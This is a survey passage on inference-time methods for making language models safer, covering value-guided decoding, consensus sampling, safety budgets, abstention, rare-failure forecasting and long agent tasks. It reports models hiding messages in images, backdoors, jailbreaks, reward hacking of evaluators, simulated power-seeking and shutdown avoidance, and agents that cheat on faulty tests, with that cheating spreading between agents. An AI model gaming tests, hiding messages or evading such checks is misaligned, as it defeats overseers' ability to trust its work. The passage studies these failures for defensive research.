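The value model $V$ estimates how good the finished answer will be if it continues from that token, $w$ sets the strength of the guidance, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To save time, the operator usually scores only the tokens that the language model ranks highest.

Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" 99% of the time and "Sorry" 1% of the time, and the value model scores "Sure" 0 and "Sorry" 1. With $w = 1$, the chance of "Sorry" rises only to 2.7%. With $w = 5$ it is 60%, and with $w = 10$ it is 99.6%.

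*Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes how weak guidance can fail. If a language model's answers lean strongly to the political left, guidance from a neutral reward model may leave them leaning left, because the method also keeps the output close to the original model's. Increasing the reward for neutral answers would help, but increasing it too much risks reward hacking or broken text. Strong guidance also lacks the protection of drawing only a few samples. Best-of-4 can make an output at most four times as likely, while guidance with $w = 10$ could make a single token up to 22,000 times as likely if the values run from 0 to 1. The guidance is then applied again at the next token.

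Much depends on whether the value model can judge partial answers. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained value model with ARGS, an earlier method that applies a reward model meant for complete answers to unfinished ones. On harmful requests, the average safety score of Qwen3-1.7B's answers rose from −6.5 to −3.5 with ARGS and to 16.3 with the trained value model. On ordinary requests, ARGS lowered the helpfulness score from 1.8 to −9.6, and the trained value model raised it to 5.5.

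These scores have no natural units. The evaluator that produced them is a reward model from the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training scores. Hu and colleagues treat the two as independent, but models from one developer tend to share mistakes, so some of the gain could be reward hacking that the evaluator did not detect.

### Intervening only where the model is unsure

Hu and colleagues argue that guidance at every token is wasteful and can lower the quality of the text. They compared several rules for deciding when to intervene, including random choice, the first few tokens of the answer, and patterns in what the model attends to. The most reliable rule used entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

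$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The method applies the guidance formula only when the entropy is above a threshold. Hu and colleagues report the best balance of quality and computation when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, although steering 80% is not sparse. Qwen3 models steered on as few as 20% of tokens matched or beat the post-trained versions in some tests. Combined with best-of-N, the method reached the same quality with a sixth to a third as many runs of the language model.

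*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also inserts its extra tokens where entropy is high. It then tries several continuations from each insertion and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its largest gains came under attacks, including one in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it.

Like the faster power samplers, these methods miss confident mistakes. In the example with "Sure" at 99%, the entropy is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two words, so with a typical threshold they would not steer the model away from the dangerous answer. Always steering the first few tokens would catch this case, but Hu and colleagues found that rule only partly effective.

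### Borrowing tokens from a smaller assistant

A small post-trained model can guide a large base model in place of a reward model. In a method called Nudging, the base model generates text as usual when its most probable next token has a probability of at least 40%. Otherwise, the small model chooses the token.

Gan, Li and Luo tested this in *To Intervene or Not* (2026) with pairs drawn from nine models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each test, before and after guidance. The assistants have 1 to 1.7 billion weights, and the base models are Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

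| Assistant guiding base model | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 11 → 27 | 58 → 48 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 11 → 59 | 58 → 45 |
| Llama guiding Llama | 11 → 58 | 58 → 51 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 32 → 54 | 40 → 40 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 32 → 67 | 40 → 47 |
| Gemma guiding Gemma | 32 → 66 | 40 → 43 |

Guidance helped with maths in every pair, though the post-trained versions of the large models scored 86% and 87%. It lowered Llama's score on TruthfulQA with every assistant. When a Qwen model guided a larger Qwen model, results fell on all six benchmarks that Gan and colleagues used.

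Results also tended to be worse when the assistant intervened often, especially when it chose more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues think that the places where the base model is unsure are often hard for the assistant too. A bad token then makes the text stranger, which leads to more uncertainty and more interventions. But when they stopped all guidance after the assistant had supplied 15% of the tokens, maths scores fell in all four pairs they tested, in one case from 67% to 58%. Frequent intervention is therefore probably a symptom of poor guidance.

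Their own method, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions, giving more weight to the more confident model. They report improvements of up to 50%, but that figure is the relative gain from a score that rose from 10% to 15% on 100 safety prompts. On the full test sets, the gains were at most two percentage points, within the margins of error. The safety scores are also hard to interpret because Nudging with one pair of models scored 10% on the 100 prompts and 90% on the full set, a difference far too large to be chance.

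### Was the behaviour already in the model?

If a base model behaves well only with such help, the good behaviour could be credited to either the model or the help. The argument for crediting the model is that selection supplies very little of the information in the answer. Picking out an output that has probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 3.3 bits for 10%, 6.6 for 1% and 13.3 for 0.01%. Picking out a particular 300-token answer from random strings of the same length would take about 5,000 bits, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. By this measure, even an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries comes almost entirely from the model. URIAL's success supports this view because its prompt contained no example of a refusal for the model to copy, although its instructions did mention harmlessness.

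On the other view, the number of bits is the wrong measure, because a single bit can separate a refusal from a bomb recipe, and something has to get that bit right on every prompt. The ability to do so may come from a reward model trained on thousands of human judgements, or from an assistant that has already had the post-training the operator wanted to avoid. A hostile judge selecting from the same candidates would return harmful answers. Strong enough guidance could also make almost any model behave well.

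Controlled comparisons can settle some cases. An operator can replace the retrieved examples with irrelevant ones, or replace the judge's choices with random ones, and measure how much of the improvement remains. The operator can also calculate how probable the final answer was under the base model with a plain prompt, which is similar to a check that Yue and colleagues ran.

However, no prompt is neutral. Pythia 12B refused either a few harmful requests or all of them, depending on the prompt, and it is hard to say which result describes the model itself. So whether the model already had a behaviour depends partly on how much prompting we count as just asking for it.

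## Can selection guarantee safe outputs?

A selection method can guarantee safe outputs only if the operator already trusts something else, such as a cost model (a judge that scores how harmful a text is), a set of correctly labelled examples, or some of the models that write the answers. Even a perfect filter for banned words guarantees only that no answer contains those words, and an answer can be dangerous without them.

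### Returning only what several models might write

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method that needs no judge. It uses $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe on the prompt, though nobody has to know which ones. Consensus sampling then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an answer from it.
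2. Find the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that answer, and average the $s$ lowest.
3. Divide the result by the average over all $k$ models, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. After a rejection, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and $s$ is two. If an answer's probabilities under the models are 4%, 5% and 6%, the lowest two average 4.5% and all three average 5%, so the method accepts the answer with probability 4.5/5, or 90%. If one model gives an answer a probability of 30% and the others give it 0.01% each, the method accepts it about 0.1% of the time. The method therefore rarely accepts an unusual answer that only one bad model is likely to give.

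Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any set $U$ of unsafe outputs,

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U)$$

where $q(U)$ is the chance that the method returns an unsafe output, $p_{(1)}(U)$ is the risk of the safest model, $p_{(2)}(U)$ is the risk of the next safest, and so on. In other words, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models.

The proof starts with one round, in which the chance of drawing a particular answer is its average probability over all $k$ models. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting the answer gives the average of its $s$ lowest probabilities. That is at most its average probability under the safest $s$ models, because no $s$ models can average less than the $s$ lowest values. Summing over all unsafe answers shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the safest $s$ models. Over $R$ rounds, the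 risk is at most $R$ times that average.

If the safest models have an average risk of one in a million and $R$ is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000. If each round accepts an answer with probability 0.3, the method abstains about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). It runs 3.2 rounds on average, so the risk is then at most 3.2 in a million.

A quantilizer similarly limits how much more likely a bad output can become, but its operator has to know which distribution to trust. Kalai and colleagues also proved that no other method can lower the worst-case risk multiplier without abstaining more often.

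### Harms that inspection can't detect

The proof doesn't depend on what is in $U$, so the limit holds for every definition of "unsafe" at once, including harms that nobody has thought of. It also covers harms that no judge could find by examining the output. A model could hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or a security hole in a long program, and Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that some of these can't be detected from the output alone. However, a model that hides a message in an image gives that image a much higher probability than an honest model would.

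Whatever the unsafe models do, they can influence the output by at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of information. With $R = 10$, that is 3.5 bits, while encoding a 20-digit card number takes 67 bits.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with 30 prompts and Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two of their three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a made-up card number in every image. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 10% with three and none with four.

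With 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, and Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so their probabilities for each image were identical, and the third source gave zero probability to every image except its own.

### Safe models may have little in common

How often the method abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of the two probabilities they give each answer. If two of three models are safe and they overlap by 20%, each round accepts an answer at least 10% of the time. With ten rounds, the method could then abstain 35% of the time. Reducing that to 1% could take 44 rounds, which would raise the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

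Overlap can shrink quickly as answers get longer. Suppose an answer has 100 places where two wordings are equally good, and one model picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40%. The models overlap by 80% on a single choice, but by only about 4% on all 100 if the choices are independent. If each model instead picks a style once per answer and keeps to it, the overlap stays at 80%. Kalai and colleagues mention that possibility, but they also cite experiments in which language models overlapped very little even when trained with identical methods.

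In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on each token instead of on whole answers. They combine several copies of a language model, each fine-tuned on a separate dataset for the same task. One of their rules assigns each possible next token the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one.

In one test, Narang and colleagues taught two models to end every reply with a joke and to begin it with a label that differed between the models. Requiring the models to agree on each token kept the jokes and suppressed the labels. They then trained a new model on the resulting text, which goes beyond selection, but using the rule directly gave similar results. However, when the rule is applied token by token, the guarantee no longer holds for whole answers. If the models' probabilities overlap by only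 half at some position, rescaling can double the probability of a bad token there, and these factors multiply over the length of an answer.

Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. One is to have a small trusted model write the answer, using short hints from larger models. Another is to use consensus sampling for short, tightly specified outputs. For instance, an operator could apply it to the decision to refuse or comply, where models can easily agree. The guarantee would then cover only that decision, not the reply that follows.

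The guarantee is also of little use if all the models fail together. To get a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) past consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $k - s$ models. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) already work on many models. For ordinary harmful requests, which base models often answer, the limit can exceed 100%, as a quantilizer's can. Consensus sampling is better suited to harms that most models would almost never cause, such as deliberate sabotage.

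Finally, the limit applies to one prompt at a time. At 3.5 bits per answer, 20 answers could be enough to leak the whole card number.

### What happens if the system must answer?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. After $R$ rejections, it shortlists up to $s$ of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. For each of these it adds up the $k - s$ highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the candidate with the highest total. The risk is then at most

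$$R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safest $s$ models, $Z$ is the chance that a round accepts an answer, and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that a forced answer is unsafe.

The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks as $R$ grows, but at practical values of $R$ it can be much larger than the first. In the example with 10 rounds, the method forces an answer 2.8% of the time. If half of those answers were unsafe, they would add 1.4 percentage points of risk, about 1,400 times the original limit of one in 100,000. The final choice also depends on the highest probabilities, which unsafe models can inflate.

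In simulations, the variant raised the "safe rate", the share of requests answered by a safe model, from 20% to 83%. Every abstention therefore lowers the original method's safe rate. The table separates abstentions from answers by unsafe models.

| Method and setting | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fewer than half the models unsafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |
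| Variant, fewer than half the models unsafe | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Original, unsafe models colluding | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Variant, unsafe models colluding | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The variant returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often as the original in both settings. But on the requests that both kinds of system are meant to serve, a larger share of its answers came from safe models. Which method is better depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. The unsafe models were simulated, and nobody checked whether the answers themselves were harmful.

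### Keeping each answer within a safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, rely on a cost model instead of on other language models. Their method, InferenceGuard, treats writing an answer as a constrained Markov decision process. This is a series of choices, here one per token, that should give the best result without exceeding a limit. Each answer starts with a safety budget $d$, and the method subtracts the cost of each new token from what remains. Leaving out a discount factor,

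$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_{\text{safety}}(x, y_{\le t}), \qquad z_0 = d$$

If the budget runs out, the answer gets an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues proved that if the best policy (rule for choosing tokens) has a finite average penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely". If it had any real chance of overspending, its average penalty would be infinite. The proof needs these assumptions:

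- The cost model can score unfinished answers and never gives a negative cost. Otherwise, harmless text later in an answer could earn back budget that harmful text had used up.
- The score for how well the answer does its task is bounded and never negative, and both this score and the model's next state meet mild continuity conditions.
- Some policy can always stay within the budget.

None of these assumptions requires the cost model to be accurate, so a bomb recipe counts as safe if the cost model gives it a cost of zero.

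The working system approximates the best policy by search. In the main tests it wrote 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, kept the best quarter and repeated, with a large penalty for going over budget. In one version, a small trained network (the critic) also predicted whether an unfinished answer would end up within the budget. If every continuation fails, the search tries again with different tokens, but after its last attempt it continues from the ones it has. It can therefore return an over-budget answer, which the best policy in the theorem would never do.

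The table shows the share of answers within the budget on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts for testing safety. Both models had already been fine-tuned, Alpaca-7B to follow instructions and Beaver-7B-v3 for safety as well.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| Best-of-200 with the same budget | 60.1% | 97.8% |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 100% |

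The version with the critic took 71 seconds per answer on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, compared with about one second for a single sample.

The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so the 100% doesn't mean that every answer was harmless. Any reward hacking that exploited the model's errors during the search would also have gone undetected in the grading. The model's average scores were also negative for most methods, which conflicts with the theorem's first assumption unless the system cuts off negative values.

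A high safety rate can also come from useless answers. ARGS, the token-level method described earlier, reached a 98.4% safety rate on Beaver when the cost model guided it, but its answers had a helpfulness score of almost zero. InferenceGuard's helpfulness score was about 10, compared with 5.8 for a single sample, so its safety rate didn't come from useless answers. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

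### Limiting the average cost

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* offers a weaker guarantee, which limits the average cost over all prompts. Its method, LARA, ranks candidates by

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for helpfulness, $c$ is the cost model's score for harm and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts. The operator chooses a budget for the average cost. A search over a small set of calibration prompts then finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets it, since a larger one would give up helpfulness for no reason.

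Limiting the average cost allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. In LARA, a lower cost means a safer answer, and costs can be negative. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +5 average −4, so they meet a budget of −4 even if the answer with a cost of +5 gives instructions for making a bomb.

LARA can use a cost model that gives negative costs or can't score unfinished answers. It assumes that the reward and cost models are fixed and give bounded scores, that some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget, and that the calibration prompts resemble the ones users will send. Even then, the exact result applies to the reward-tilted distribution, which best-of-N only approximates. For methods that guide each token, $\lambda$ is only a well-motivated setting.

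The researchers tested budgets from −2 to −5 using best-of-20 with a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. With no penalty for harm, the average cost was −3.5. Meeting a budget of −4 required a $\lambda$ of 0.6, which gave an average cost of −4.13. A budget of −4.5 required a $\lambda$ of 17.4, and no value could meet a budget of −5. The average cost stayed within every achievable budget, but the researchers didn't report what share of individual answers were safe.

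Lower cost scores may not have meant safer answers. When GPT-4o-mini rated the best-of-20 answers, changing $\lambda$ had almost no effect on the harmlessness ratings. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini did not separate harmlessness from helpfulness well, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for their main grading models. That is plausible, but the main graders came from the same line of safety research as LARA's training data, so human ratings would be a better test. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model with separate reward and cost models, gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness under both kinds of grading.

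### Deciding when to abstain

Kalai and colleagues count every abstention as safe, so a system that never answers would be rated perfectly safe. A guarantee about risk is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate. An operator also has to decide what to do after an abstention, such as passing the request to a person.

One rule is to answer only when several models agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this with four models from different families. On MATH-500, all four agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. On the science questions in GPQA, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were correct, because the models shared some of their errors. These results are only indirect evidence about conduct, but shared errors would also limit a panel of models that judges harm.

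Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried to separate reliable agreement from shared mistakes. They sampled eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight initially agreed on 746 questions, but were wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). To find such cases, their system measures whether the eight explanations support one another, then retrieves evidence against the answer and asks the model again. Across the tests, the model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers after this challenge, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones.

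The system combines the two checks into a score and answers only when the score is high enough. Wang and colleagues set the threshold using questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the errors among the questions the system would answer, then calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above the chosen limit. For example, if they tested only one threshold and the system answered 100 questions, they could certify an error rate of at most 15% with 95% confidence only if it made eight errors or fewer. Testing many thresholds requires a stricter standard for each. A score that predicts errors poorly makes the system abstain more often but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

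With a certified error limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering all of them gave an error rate of 13.4%, already below the limit, so the practical benefit was the drop to 9.0%, which required leaving almost half the questions unanswered.

The same procedure could certify a limit on harmful answers if people labelled enough examples correctly. However, it assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration set. That assumption fails if an attacker searches for prompts that get past the threshold, or if ordinary users start asking different things.

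## Does good behaviour on single answers carry over to long tasks and rare situations?

A system that gives one harmful answer in 10,000 will give about 100,000 in a billion answers. Its developer could easily miss the problem before release, because a test of 1,000 answers would contain no harmful ones 90% of the time. The risk of failure can also add up within a single job when the system is an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions such as running code or sending email. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result.

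### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. Each group started from a question that at least one leading model had got wrong at least once in four tries.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant. All five scored 100% when one success was enough. Across the 18 models, the gap between the score requiring every answer to be right and the score requiring only one ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

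These results concern competence rather than good behaviour, and Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in a way that makes failures more common than in ordinary use. The results are mildly encouraging for selection, since a right answer was usually available for a good judge to pick. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a model that misreads a picture may be no better at judging answers about it.

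### Forecasting failures before they happen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They call a prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer its elicitation probability. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest, and a small test is unlikely to include them. The method estimates how risky those prompts will be:

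1. Measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest and fit a curve to how they rise as prompts get rarer.
3. Extend the curve to the number of prompts that users will send.

The curve is

$$-\log Q(n) = K\,n^{-c}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, and $K$ and $c$ come from the fit. Its shape comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

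Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and extrapolating along the curve means assuming that it falls by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer. For one prompt in 100,000 it would be about 1.8, so that prompt would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though the riskiest prompts in the test almost never did.

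Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude assistants and their base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, including smaller test sets, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than drawing many samples. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts.

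They also forecast how often an assistant would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under different system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before users reach it). Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The assistant was answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not reflect what a model would do when acting freely.

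Measuring small probabilities now takes fewer samples. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

An operator who selects among answers would need to make these measurements on the whole system, including the judge, because selection might remove nearly all the failures on ordinary prompts but few on the riskiest ones, which would change the shape of the curve. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, while a popular service may handle millions of times as many. Repeated sampling also makes a rare failure more likely to turn up for a person who is looking for the worst output.

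### A thousand steps in a row

If each step of a task goes right with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $t$ steps without a mistake is $p^t$. For 1,000 steps that each go right 99.9% of the time, this is about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a system can complete with probability $s$:

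$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At the same 99.9% success rate per step, the system could complete a task of about 693 steps half the time, but it could reach a 99% completion rate only on tasks of about 10 steps or fewer. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, it could make a mistake on only about one step in 100,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant and that nobody corrects a mistake. The table shows how the result changes when errors cluster in certain tasks or the agent can correct them. Each row describes tasks of 1,000 steps. The last column gives the chance that at least one of four complete attempts succeeds, in which case a perfect judge could pick it.

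| How errors occur | One attempt | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One step in 1,000, independently | 37% | 84% |
| One step in 10,000 on half the tasks, 19 in 10,000 on the rest | 53% | 74% |
| Every step on one task in 1,000, and none on the others | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| One step in 1,000, but the agent fixes nine in ten | 90% | 99.99% |

The first three rows have the same average error rate per step. When mistakes cluster in fewer tasks, a single attempt is more likely to succeed, but further attempts help less, as with single answers.

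When AI agents try the same task several times, their attempts tend to have the same result. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. All the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

It is less clear whether the error rate stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant rate roughly fitted METR's results. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes. A constant rate predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, and METR estimated that it did so on 15-minute tasks. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

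Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls during a task. Zhao objects that METR's success curves can't show this. If some tasks are harder than others, the failure rate can appear to fall in the overall curve even when it is constant or rising within every task.

Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of adding up numbers from a list over many turns, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that error rates can instead fall at some points in a sequence, so assuming that errors are independent can also make long outputs look less reliable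 than they are.

Selecting at every step, before a mistake enters the record, can make an enormous difference. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. This takes just over a million moves. For each move, they drew answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a step is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers agree, the chance of getting through $t$ steps with a required lead of $k$ votes is

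$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-t}$$

If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 37%. Sampling answers at each step until one leads by two votes raises that chance to 99.9%. This calculation assumes independent votes, and some steps in the experiment were much harder than others, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which were often signs of confusion. They also gave the model a correct strategy and only the information it needed for the next move.

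Voting works here because the model is nearly always right about each small step. That accuracy is harder to achieve when selecting for good conduct. Someone could divide a fraud into steps that each look harmless, such as copying an address or changing a payment date, and a judge that saw only one step at a time might accept them all.

### How one bad example changes the rate

What an agent has just read can change its behaviour far more than sampling does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer and so failed correct code. The instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed. Agents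 that made the faulty test pass anyway were cheating.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheat the tests had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teams in that comparison produced their own cheats, so the agents that saw one may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid also planted cheats and compared agents working on the same set of problems. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%, and of GPT-4.1 agents from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

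Luna's 44% without any cheat in view is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. The wording of the instructions can make a difference that large. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and weren't told this.

Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

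Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating also depends on the task.

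All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The agents were assistants, so base models may behave differently. Still, the results show that a base rate measured in one context may not hold in another, as with Pythia's two prompts. If lone agents cheat 7% of the time on every problem, four independent attempts would all be cheats about once in 42,000 problems. At a 94% rate, all four would be cheats 78% of the time, leaving even a perfect judge with no honest attempt to choose.

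The visible tests would be the worst way to choose among attempts, because they rejected every honest solution. Using them to pick from four attempts by lone agents would raise the chance of returning a cheat from 7% to 25%. If later agents could see that cheat in the record, they would be far more likely to cheat too. An operator could keep rejected candidates out of the record, though Vaid leaves open whether that would stop cheating from spreading.

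### Actions that can't be undone

Selection works best when the operator can compare candidates before any of them takes effect. Text is easy to compare because discarded answers have no effect. An agent can also write four versions of an email or a command for a judge to assess, or run four versions of a program on copies of the data. But it can't send all four emails and keep the one that gets the best reply. When the result depends on other people, or on a system the operator can't copy, the judge has to predict what each action would do.

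If the prediction is wrong, the operator may be able to undo the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- Someone has a complete record of how things were before.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can put them back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Deleting a message fails the third condition if someone has already read it. A refund, for example, can partly repair some harm, but no backup can make a disclosure private again. Even undoing a file edit can do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased changes someone else had made in the meantime.

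They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes and put 115 of them in the least reversible one. These draft labels may overstate how reversible the tools are. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 tools were rated less reversible.

The danger of an action can also depend on what came before it. Fetching a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could leak it in the request. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had manipulated an agent. A rule that required approval before any change would have caught the harmful action in 18 of the 29 cases they could trace. A rule that also required approval for possible leaks after the agent had read data would have caught all 29. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, this added only nine requests for approval to the first rule's 1,895. The replay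 doesn't show whether people would have refused to approve the harmful actions.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or prompt can't make an irreversible action easier to undo, but developers can redesign the tools or delay such actions. For example, an agent could draft a set of payments and have a judge check them together before it sends any money. The operator could then select among complete plans much as it would among single answers.

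Abstaining partway through a task is riskier when some of its steps can't be undone. An agent that stops after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking a new one may leave the customer worse off than if it had never started.
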